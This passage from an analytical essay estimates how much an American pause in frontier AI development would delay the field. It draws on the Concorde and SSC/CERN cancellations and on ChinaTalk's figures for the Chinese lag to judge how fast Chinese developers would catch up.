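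Researchers might move as well. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, according to Qian. She says that leading Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much, and that researchers prefer American companies partly for their computing power and the chance to see the frontier advance. A long pause would weaken that last attraction. About half of the SSC's scientists left physics, but they had lost their jobs, and a pause of a few months would not require layoffs.

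### How fast followers moved after the Americans stopped

In both cases, the followers finished what they had already started at about the same pace and went no further. After the Senate vote of 1971, Britain and France built the Concordes they had planned and dropped the improved version. American and Japanese money helped CERN avoid the slower two-stage plan, so it moved a little faster than it otherwise would have. In the model's terms, s was about 1 for work under way and close to 0 for anything beyond it.

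Chinese companies could also finish the models they were already training and keep learning from the last American releases, so they would probably come close to the American level quickly. After that, they would depend on their own research and computing power, and how fast they progressed would matter most.

ChinaTalk's two figures for the Chinese lag, six to seven months with American help and about 13 without it, allow a rough estimate of that pace. If American companies stopped and Chinese computing power kept growing as before, Chinese developers would need about 13 months to pass the American level by their own efforts. That is half the former pace:

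s ≈ 6.5 / 13 = 0.5

By this estimate, a one-year American pause would delay the frontier by the full year, and an 18-month pause would delay it by about 15 or 16 months. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the figures behind it. It would be too high if the chip rules kept tightening, and too low if chips became easier to buy or the Chinese government spent much more.

European governments did not respond to the American cancellations by spending more. Britain and France capped Concorde production, and CERN's members cut their contributions as American and Japanese money arrived. But neither a faster airliner nor a larger collider would have brought those governments military power or much revenue. China would have stronger reasons to spend on AI, though for now more money would not quickly buy the chips its companies lack.
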